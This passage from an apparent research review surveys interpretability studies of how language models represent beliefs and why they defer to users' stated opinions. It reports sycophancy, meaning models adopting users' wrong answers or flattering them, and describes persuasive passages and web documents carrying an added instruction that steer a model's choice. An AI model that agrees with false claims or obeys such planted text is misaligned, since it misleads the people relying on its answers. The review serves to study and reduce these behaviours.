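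In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked whether beliefs have a selector of their own. Here a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting, in Alice's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. The researchers learned a set of directions that controlled the choice for one kind of sentence and applied them unchanged to the others. They measured success as

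$$\text{transfer} = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

where *f* is the share of answers that change. A score of 0 means that the directions do no better on other kinds of sentence than random ones, and 1 means that they do as well as on their own kind. The average was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism.

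Beliefs did not stand out from the other kinds of sentence. Directions learned from paintings worked less well on the other kinds in all three models, so paintings stood out to some extent. Probes also grouped beliefs with reported speech, and paintings with films and dreams. A written note is arguably more like reported speech than like a painting, so it might share even more with a belief than a painting does. However, these groupings come from probes and don't show what the models use.

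The main limitation is that the prompts state the belief outright, as a note would, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what Alice saw. The models in this experiment were probably too small to do that reliably. In the paper on belief and reality, none of the three models with about 3 billion weights could consistently infer a belief from what a character saw, but three models with 7 billion could. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing whom the character saw changed an inferred belief in 99 percent of cases but never changed a stated one. A finding about stated beliefs may therefore miss the inference step, which is the step most likely to be specific to minds.

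A smaller experiment in the companion paper did use contents that the model had to infer. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions that controlled an inferred belief also controlled the inferred colour in a painting, with a score of 0.996 out of 1. This suggests that the model stores the two results in almost the same form, even if it reaches them by different routes. Steele and colleagues report this comparison for only one model.

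### Beliefs and photographs in one model

The most direct comparison is in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College. It examines Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the three models in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks. In the story of Ana's keys, the drawer is the original location, the content of Ana's belief and the correct answer, so activity that tracks one of these seems to track all three. Sahin used matched sets of prompts that systematically vary an agent's beliefs, the state of the world and the correct answer, which makes it possible to tell which one a head tracks.

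Sahin combined causal mediation, the family of methods that includes activation patching, with representational similarity analysis, which compares the activity patterns that different prompts produce. According to the thesis's abstract, a group of heads in the middle layers tracks whether an initial representation still matches the current state of the world. These heads affected the model's answers for both beliefs and photographs, although the photograph prompts involved no agent. Another group in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that models might solve classic false-belief tests by reusing a general mechanism for detecting such mismatches.

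The heads that retrieve the answer seem much like the answer lookback, though nobody has shown that they are the same heads. The middle-layer heads are harder to match to a step in Prakash and colleagues' account. The restaurant stories in that study contain no false beliefs, so answering questions about them doesn't require detecting a difference between a belief and the facts. Sahin's heads may therefore be an additional mechanism rather than the lookbacks described another way.

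Sahin's result is the best evidence so far that a language model uses some of the same parts to answer questions about beliefs and photographs. It also seems to be evidence against the model having merely memorised familiar false-belief stories. But the result comes from a single model, and an attention head that matters for both kinds of question may matter more for one than the other.

The result may also not extend to documents, because a photograph is outdated rather than false. Heads that track any difference from the present would respond to both the photograph and Ana's belief, so their involvement in both doesn't show how the model handles a false claim about the present. It is also unclear whether these heads play any part when a model agrees with a user who has been wrong from the start, because that user never had a correct view that became outdated.

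Some heads could also matter only for beliefs. To answer a question about Ana's belief, a model has to work out whether she saw her brother move the keys, whereas a photograph taken before the move shows them in the drawer no matter who was watching. Heads for this extra step would be compatible with everything in Sahin's abstract. A researcher could look for them by patching between stories in which Ana does and doesn't see the move, switching off the heads with the largest effect, and asking the model what the photograph shows. If the model still answered correctly, the researcher could ask it about an inventory list that someone either did or didn't update after the move. If switching off the heads made the model fail on the list, that would suggest that they track whether new information reached a source, not what a person saw.

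## "I believe", "she believes" and the wording of belief statements

Carla and Noor are characters in a story, but a user who types "I think the keys are in the drawer" is also the person asking for an answer. Language models make two opposite mistakes with a user's false belief. When asked what the user believes, they often deny that the user believes it, and when asked what is true, they often give the false belief as their answer. Both mistakes are more common with "I believe" than with "Mary believes" or "they believe".

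### Asking a model what the user believes

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In one KaBLE task, the prompt has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. X is true in 500 of these questions and false in the other 500. The correct answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. A parallel task is about someone else's belief, as in "Mary believes that X".

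Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3 percent less likely to confirm a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). When the belief belonged to a third person, Mary, the drop was only 1.6 percent. Older models had drops of 38.6 percent for the user and 15.5 percent for Mary. The drop has therefore almost disappeared for other people's beliefs, but not for the user's. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) gives the newer models' average scores on false beliefs as 95 percent for other people and 62.6 percent for the user.

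Individual models differed widely. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 percent of the user's true beliefs and 64.4 percent of the false ones. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, confirmed over 90 percent of the true beliefs and 14.4 percent of the false ones.

James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 percent". Zou attributes this to models lacking a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

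The gap between the user and Mary could also come from what users normally want when they ask these questions, even if the model represents both beliefs equally well. People rarely ask what they themselves believe, so a model might interpret "Do I believe that X?" as a clumsy way of asking whether X is true. "Does Mary believe that X?" is an ordinary comprehension question that can be taken literally.

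### Correcting the fact instead of reporting the view

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task with ten open-weight models. In one question, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and the model has to say whether the user supposes this. Gemma 3 12B correctly replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but wrongly concluded that the answer was no.

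This kind of fact-checking was the most common strategy, appearing in 43 percent of a sample of 9,000 answers. When the claim was false, 25 percent of the answers that checked it were correct, compared with 76 percent of the others. To test whether fact-checking causes the mistake, Nguyen and Salim added a sentence telling the model to answer the question about the user's stated belief instead of fact-checking. The table shows how often each model confirmed the user's belief when the verb was "believe".

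| Beliefs confirmed (%) | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
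| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

These are the most recent results for the first-person task, though Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models. Larger models mostly do better, except for the last one, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for any one token. But size and age don't predict scores well across families. Gemma 3 4B scored 79 percent, higher than GPT-4o's earlier 64.4 percent and higher than two newer, larger Qwen models. A difference in how the models interpret the question would explain this better than a difference in ability, and the last column also suggests this.

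The size of the improvement is less certain. Because the correct answer is always yes, a model that agreed with everything would score 100 percent. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not for the word "yes". Telling the model that it "may or may not" check facts also raised accuracy on false claims, from 48 to 57 percent averaged over four verbs. Forbidding fact-checking raised it to 81 percent, and requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37 percent. The first two instructions both mention "the user's stated belief", so part of the improvement may come from that reminder.

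The best evidence that models judge whether the user is right comes from the verb "doubt". With "I seriously doubt that X", models confirmed the doubt in 69 percent of cases when X was false and 54 percent when X was true. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models confirm more often when X is true. The reversal is expected if models say yes when the user's attitude fits the facts, but not if they merely avoid repeating false claims.

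Nguyen and Salim tried 18 wordings and compared models' accuracy on true and false claims. The difference ranged from 50 points higher on true claims, for "I vaguely remember", to 14 points lower, for "I seriously doubt". For "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims. "Remember" is a questionable test because people normally use it only for things that really happened, so a model could reasonably deny that someone remembers the First Crusade being against Buddhists. That objection doesn't apply to "I am certain", which had a gap of 49 points. Similarly, the five largest models did well when the user claimed to be 0 to 80 percent confident, but at 100 percent confidence their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percent.

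Nguyen and Salim also measured attention inside the models. When the claim was false, the last token of the prompt attended more to the claim before wrong answers than before right ones, and this difference was reliable in nine of the ten models. They then reduced this attention while the model wrote its answer by adding a negative number to the relevant attention scores. Adding −2 cuts a claim token's weight to about 14 percent of its former size, before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the attention raised accuracy on the user's false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. Accuracy on whether the same claims were true barely changed, from 83 to 80 percent, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes. None of the other nine models clearly improved, so attention to the claim is a cause of the mistake in Llama 3.1 8B but may only accompany it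 in the others.

### Agreeing with "I believe" and with "they believe"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied the opposite mistake, in which a model adopts a user's false belief as its answer. They gave seven models, each with about 7 billion weights, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Before each question they put a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

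In other versions, the user first claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or expert in the subject, or the prompt described such a person in the third person and reported what "they believe". The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the wrong answer it was offered.

| Agreement with the wrong answer (%) | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
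|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 43 | 40 | 23 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 49 | 46 | 24 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 63 | 62 | 40 | 45 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 78 | 78 | 51 | 61 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65 | 64 | 43 | 43 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51 | 58 | 46 | 48 |
| Falcon 7B | 91 | 88 | 77 | 71 |

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested agreed more with statements worded "I believe" than with those worded "they believe", at every level of expertise. They put the average difference at 13.6 points, although their full results give averages of 19 points for beginners, 15 for intermediates and 14 for experts. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) cites more recent controlled experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which first-person wording also increased agreement.

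Wang and colleagues conclude that models ignore expertise because they do not represent it. That fits the first-person results, where agreement differed by less than five points across the three levels of expertise in six of the seven models, but not the third-person results. There, the four models trained to follow instructions agreed with an expert more than with a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. These models can evidently use a description of someone's expertise, but they do not use it when that person is the user.

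The percentages overstate how often the models switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one. They include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, and some of those wrong answers would have matched the user's by chance. This matters most for OPT, Pythia and Falcon, because these older models do little better than guessing on MMLU.

To find where the answer changes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to its internal state after an earlier layer and so gives the answer it would produce if it stopped there. They scored each option *x* by its position between the lowest and highest logits of the four options:

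$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

An option scores 1 if it is the model's favourite at a given layer and 0 if it is the least favoured. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the correct answer and the user's answer had similar scores for the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer moved ahead on the plain question, while the user's answer moved ahead when the prompt included the opinion. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shift came at about layer 22 of 28. With the opinion present, Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so "overridden" is slightly misleading, as the opinion seems to prevent that preference from forming.

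The logit lens is only observational, so Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two prompts. Moving the plain run's state into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36 percent, and the reverse patch raised agreement on plain questions to 47 percent. But they patched layer 32, the last layer, where the state already contains a nearly finished answer, so replacing it would change the output regardless of what made the two runs differ. Patching layers 16 to 19 would have been a better test of where the user's opinion takes effect.

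In a similar comparison of grammatical person, "I believe" and "they believe" had almost the same effect on Llama's provisional answers until about layer 24. After that, the first-person version moved the answers further from those given to the plain question. Because this measure is based on the model's provisional output, it is largely another measure of the difference in behaviour. It does not show that the model uses different components to handle the user's belief.

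### Whether one account can cover both mistakes

Suzgun and colleagues found that models often fail to acknowledge that a user holds a belief, while Wang and colleagues found that models too readily accept the user's belief as fact. A trained tendency to agree with the user cannot explain both results, because in the KaBLE task models often say no even though "yes, you believe that" is both the agreeable answer and the correct one.

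A failure to select the right information could explain why a model gives the truth when asked about a belief, and the belief when asked about the truth. Steele and colleagues found that models store believed and real colours in much the same form and choose between them when they reach the question. If the selection were simply unreliable, though, we might expect both mistakes to be about equally common on the same claims.

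Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both kinds of experiment, and its results do not fit this expectation. After "I believe that X", where X was false, it was wrong 41 percent of the time about whether the user believed X, but only 17 percent of the time about whether X was true. It leaned towards the facts on these claims, but on Wang and colleagues' exam questions it gave the user's wrong answer almost half the time.

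A better explanation may be that the model answers the factual question by default and treats the user's remark as one piece of evidence. KaBLE's claims have clear-cut answers, so the model's knowledge outweighs the remark, and it denies that the user holds the belief because the claim is false. Many exam questions are hard for a model of this size, so the remark outweighs its knowledge and it agrees with the user. If so, neither mistake requires a fault in a dedicated mechanism for the user's beliefs.

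The effect of certainty is compatible with this too. "I am certain" made models more likely to reject a user's false belief in Nguyen and Salim's study, but Bhalla and Gligorić found that more certain wording generally made models more likely to agree. They used moral dilemmas, debate questions and choices between two written answers, none of which had an established correct answer. They measured the influence of an opinion as

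$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{user favours it})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{user opposes it})}$$

On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average *S* of 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 had 0.52, so they gave an answer about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often, respectively, when the user favoured it. A confident assertion might lead any model to focus on the claim itself, then correct it if the model has firm knowledge to the contrary and agree otherwise. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different models and different questions.

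Reliability alone cannot explain why the user's opinion influences a model's answers more than anyone else's. If it could, users who claimed to be experts would have more influence than users who claimed to be beginners, as was the case for third parties in the instruction-tuned models. Training that rewards agreement with the user could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the versions of OPT and Falcon tested also favored the user's opinion by wide margins without any training on human approval. Perhaps even a model trained only to continue text assigns a higher probability to answers that follow from what the speaker has just said.

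Under the two accounts, a model's knowledge of a claim should affect its answers differently. If the model answers the factual question by default, it should deny the user's belief less often and adopt the claim more often when its knowledge is weaker. If it has a separate difficulty representing what the user believes, its denials should not depend much on its knowledge. Nguyen and Salim suggest relating their results to a model's knowledge of each claim, but have not done so. A full test would also include Mary and a written note, to see whether the model treats the user's claims differently from all others or only from those of people in stories.

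### How "thinks" changes the answer

In these experiments the prompt states the belief. The verb in the question can still affect the answer when a model has to infer a belief from a story. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested this with 41 open-weight models and existing data from 613 people. In one of their 12 stories, David stores some wine in the garage. While he is out for snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. In the true-belief version, David is there when she moves it. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or an indirect cue of the form "David looks for the wine in the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

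Varying the order in which the story mentioned the two places gave 192 passages in all. Fourteen of the 41 models, or 34 percent, were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were correct 74.5 percent of the time, and the average was 56.4 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. People scored 82.7 percent. Each tenfold increase in a model's size added about 8 points. All seven larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4 percent.

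These scores come mostly from small models that complete a sentence without reasoning first, so they don't represent the best current systems. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 in every condition assigned close to 100 percent probability to the container that matched the character's false belief, while GPT-4o assigned it 43 percent in one condition and about 77 percent in another. Consistency is still a problem. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a stricter test that requires correct answers to several versions of the same question. People scored 87.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, up from the best score in 2023, which was GPT-4's 12.3.

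Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to name the original place, the garage, after "thinks" than after "looks for", which matters for any comparison between beliefs and documents. The effect appeared with the story held constant, so "thinks" raises accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones. Among people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original place by about 2.8, which would raise a 70 percent chance to about 87 percent.

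This is probably because speakers tend to say "David knows" when David is right, so "David thinks" weakly suggests that he is wrong. Models could learn this from how people use the word. The word's effect on people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than it affected any model's. A model can therefore learn what "thinks" usually implies and still be much worse than people at working out who knows what.

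"States" and "says" may not carry the same hint as "thinks". If a model does better on "Where does Ana think the keys are?" than on "Where does the note state the keys are?", the difference could come from the verb. An ablation that impaired only the answers about Ana could also be misleading, because the attention heads it switched off might carry only that hint.

Adding "Ana says" would help separate the two explanations, if the story makes clear that she is sincere. "Ana thinks" differs from it only in the verb, and "the note says" differs from it only in the source. The experiment would also need stories in which Ana watches her brother move the keys. The correct answer in those stories is the bowl, so a model that relied on the hint in "thinks" would be more likely to get it wrong.

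## Attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion

Wang and colleagues found roughly where a user's opinion changes a model's answer, but not which components carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion's effect to a small number of attention heads that act before the model retrieves its answer. These heads are the best candidates so far for a separate pathway that carries the user's view. But nobody seems to have tested whether they respond the same way when the claim comes from another person or a document.

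### Three versions of each question

Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice MMLU questions about science, medicine and engineering. In one, the correct answer is D, helium, and option B is hydrogen. The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options. The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion, but B is helium and D is hydrogen. Every prompt ends with the opening of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's answer.

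The model answers D to the plain prompt and B to the other two. B is wrong for the opinion prompt, where the user's opinion changed the answer, but correct for the prompt with swapped labels, where B is now the label for helium. A component that matters for both changes probably helps retrieve answers in general, while one that matters only for the opinion prompt may carry the opinion.

Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still found the right answer after they swapped the letters or the texts of the options, and changed its answer to match at least one wrong opinion from the user. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8 percent of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. If several wrong opinions changed the answer, they used the one with the strongest effect. The results therefore describe what happens inside the model when it adopts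 a user's wrong opinion, but are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

They then copied the last token's internal state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. Recovery is again the share of the gap in Δ between the two runs that the patch closes, where Δ is here the logit of D minus the logit of B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ is 5 in the plain run, −3 in the opinion run and −5 in the label-swapped run. If a patch at layer 14 raises Δ to 1 in the opinion run, recovery is 4/8, or 0.5. If the same patch raises Δ only to −4.9 in the label-swapped run, recovery is 0.1/10, or 0.01. In that case, the last token would already contain something that favours the user's answer, but the model would not yet have retrieved an answer from the options.

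The real results for Llama are similar. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the opinion run, it began to rise at around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token about five layers before the model retrieves its answer. The logit lens does not detect this early stage because the opinion is not yet in a form that resembles an answer. The turning point that Wang and colleagues found with the logit lens, at layers 16 to 19, is where the wrong answer appears, after the opinion has already begun to have an effect.

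### Which heads carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched one head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, heads that mattered in the opinion run also mattered in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects. Chen and colleagues call these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, another group, which they call opinion heads, mattered in the opinion run, but the correlation between the two effects was only 0.26.

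Probes support this division. When the prompt contained an opinion, probes on the opinion heads' output predicted the user's wrong answer well but not the correct answer. Probes on the retrieval heads' output predicted whichever answer the model was about to give.

The table shows how concentrated the opinion signal is in each of the three models. Sycophancy starts at 100 percent in the patching column because of how Chen and colleagues chose the questions.

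| Model | Answer retrieval begins | Sycophancy after patching opinion heads | Most accuracy regained by ablating one head | Most plain accuracy lost by ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 28 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 18 points | 5 points |

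In Llama, switching off a few opinion heads together removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy when the user stated no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the signal, so no single ablation reduced sycophancy nearly as much.

Chen and colleagues tested the ablation only on questions the model could answer unaided, paired with wrong user opinions. They didn't test whether the ablated model could still use a correct suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong. If it couldn't, the ablation would have removed useful in-context updating along with the sycophancy.

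### Other wordings, and "Are you sure?"

A head that only copies an answer letter, such as B, might seem to carry an opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patching with trivia questions that have no answer letters, with opinions that the user gives in a later turn, and with descriptions that share no words with the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. In a fourth version, the user rejects the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another.

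| Version, in Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation between early heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia question without letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion in a later turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Description of the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each version with the original prompt. The last row compares it with a conversation in which the user rejects the model's answer and names a different one.

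To find out what the opinion heads carry, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, while moving an opinion head's output had only about one-fifth of that effect. They conclude that an opinion head mostly carries a reference, something like "the answer the user named", rather than the letter or word itself. Such a reference only works in a prompt where the model can look up that answer. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found work similarly. There too, the last token first contains a tag and only later the word itself.

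Pushback without a suggested answer seems to work differently. Some early heads contributed to the change of answer after "Are you sure?", even though they did not promote the user's answer when the user named one. Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original answer once the user had questioned it, so Chen and colleagues think they suppress that answer. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads for pushback. Gemma changed its answer on only 12 questions, too few to analyse.

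A user who says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" expresses the belief that the model's answer is wrong. If the opinion heads represented what the user believes, they should probably be about as active here as when the user names an answer. But only four of the top ten carry over, which suggests that the heads process a proposed answer rather than the user's beliefs.

### Would a note use the same heads?

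Chen and colleagues did not test whether the opinion heads matter less when the same wrong answer comes from a textbook or another person rather than the user.

The closest test is in one of their appendices. To find out whether the opinion heads exist before a model learns to hold conversations, they also examined the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which only continues text. In such a model, "I" doesn't clearly refer to the user, so they replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Early heads again carried the wrong answer. When they gave the same statement to the instruction-tuned model, seven of its ten strongest early heads were also among the base model's ten strongest.

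Chen and colleagues don't report how much these heads overlap with the heads for "I believe". The base model has early heads that carry a stated answer even when the prompt has no user, which is some evidence that the route carries claims in general, not just users' opinions. Instruction tuning strengthened this route. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the retrieval heads barely changed. The tuning may have rewarded agreement with the user or the use of whatever information the prompt supplies.

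The wording of the prompts could also matter. The user's remark and the opening of the model's reply both contain "I believe the answer is". A head could find the earlier occurrence of those words and collect a reference to whatever follows, and this would work equally well if the words were in a note. Chen and colleagues tested whether the opinion heads are standard induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. None was, but a head that collected a reference instead of copying a token would fail the copying half of that test. In Mistral, 5 of the 20 opinion heads were in the top 5 percent of all heads at finding repeated sequences, compared with about one expected by chance.

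A fuller test would use the same question with "I believe the answer is (B)", "Mary believes the answer is (B)" and "The textbook states that the answer is (B)". The researcher would find the important early heads for each version, switch off the ones for "I believe", and see which versions still lead the model to answer (B). If only the "I believe" version lost its effect, that would be good evidence for a separate route for the user's claims. Shapira and colleagues have compared sources by pruning weights, but not with these heads.

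Even if the model has a separate route for the user's claims, that route may not be a mechanism for representing the user's beliefs. The damaged model should therefore also be tested on what the user believes, what the textbook states, and where Ana thinks her keys are. If it no longer adopted the user's mistake but could still report it, it would have lost only a way of acting on the belief. If it could report neither the user's belief nor Ana's, but could still report what the textbook states, the heads would look much more like part of a belief mechanism. Chen and colleagues include no false-belief questions, so it is unknown how the opinion heads relate to the heads that Sahin found for both beliefs and photographs.

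In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added hints that gave a third party's opinion, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", to medical exam questions. A wrong hint from the physician lowered accuracy from roughly 60 percent to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student lowered it much less.

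According to the logit lens, the physician's answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. This match is weak evidence about how the two kinds of claim enter the model. The logit lens can only detect an answer once the model has begun to retrieve it, so any source that changes the answer should produce a crossover at about this point. Joswin and colleagues did not look for individual heads, but the two studies share two models, so it would be easy to patch the opinion heads on the physician prompts.

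### Persuasive passages and web pages

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of text that is not presented as the user's opinion. They gave the model a factual question and inserted, before the answer options, a passage that argued for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. The comparison prompt had a neutral sentence instead. In a second task, the model chose which of four web documents best answered a query, and one document contained an added instruction to favour it.

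Sun and colleagues found that a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect in all four model families they tested. The most important one in Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17, copies whichever option it attends to, so the passage only has to redirect the head's attention to affect the answer. Restoring just the head's original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points on average, compared with 47 points for restoring its whole output.

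Answer retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B also begins at layer 17, and Chen and colleagues consider the retrieval heads they found consistent with the ones in this study. A user's opinion, a persuasive passage and a manipulated web page therefore probably all change the answer through similar late heads. This is only weak evidence that models handle the three sources alike, because the late heads select an option regardless of what led to it, and they also matter in the label-swapped prompt, which contains no misleading claim.

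Sun and colleagues found a band of earlier heads that attend to key words in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer. These heads change the internal states of the answer options, whereas Chen and colleagues' opinion heads write to the last token. The change makes the wrong option attract the late head's attention. It is largely one-dimensional, and artificially increasing it for any option made the model more likely to choose that option.

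The model may use separate routes for documents and users, but the order of the prompt could also explain this difference. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Sun and colleagues' passage comes before the options, so the option tokens can take up information from it. In the conversations where the user objects in a later turn, the options come first, so the opinion can only affect tokens after them. An experiment that put the user's opinion before the options and the passage after them would distinguish between the two explanations.

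Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the late heads. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and preserved about 95 percent of the decisions the models got right without persuasion. If the correction also stopped models from following "I believe the answer is (B)", that would confirm that the two kinds of influence share the late stage, though not the early one.

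### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two kinds of prompt. In one, the user says they believe an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement containing the answer is true or false, and the statement is not attributed to anyone. For each kind, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed when the answer was wrong instead of right. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent.

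Models therefore seem to use many of the same heads to register that a claim is wrong, whether or not a user makes it. But these are probably not the heads that carry the user's opinion. Both of the user prompts that Pandey compared contain an opinion, one right and one wrong, so a head that simply carried the opinion would be active in both and would not stand out. Chen and colleagues similarly object that this comparison probably finds heads for truthfulness rather than for opinions.

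That would explain why the two ablations had opposite effects. Switching off the opinion heads would remove information about the user's opinion, and it made Llama less sycophantic. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B would instead remove the signal that the opinion is wrong, and when Pandey did this, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28 to 81 percent.

Not all other models follow this pattern. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong opinion, and switching off the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' output with its average had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other components compensating in such a large model.

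Pandey also argues that the shared heads control deference rather than knowledge, because Gemma-2-2B judged statements about as accurately without them (70 percent) as with them (69 percent). The same comparison in Qwen3-8B is uninformative because the model scored 50 percent both times, no better than guessing.

The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is also weaker when heads are ranked by patching. The two lists shared 21 of their top 32 heads when Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed, but only 3 of their top 15 when Pandey ranked them by how much patching each one changed the answer. In two smaller models, the lists shared 10 and 11 of their top 15 heads by the same patching test. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the most concentrated opinion heads, therefore has the weakest causal evidence for shared heads.

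### Is sycophancy one thing?

Several studies examine whether sycophancy is a single process. The user is the source in all of them, so they cannot show whether a model would process a note differently. They are still relevant to how far findings about the opinion heads generalise, because a mechanism for one kind of sycophancy may not explain the others.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery. In one example, a user says "I believe 18-12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal state without the behaviour from its average state with it. They then steered the model by adding the resulting direction to its internal state as it answered.

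In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering towards flattery was similarly selective. These results are good evidence that a model can flatter and sycophantically agree through different processes.

These results are weaker evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement than they appear, because a single tendency to agree could produce both. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards "agree more" would therefore raise agreement with false claims and leave agreement with true ones at its maximum. The researchers steered genuine agreement downwards, and steering towards "agree less" would lower agreement with true claims and leave agreement with false ones near its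 minimum.

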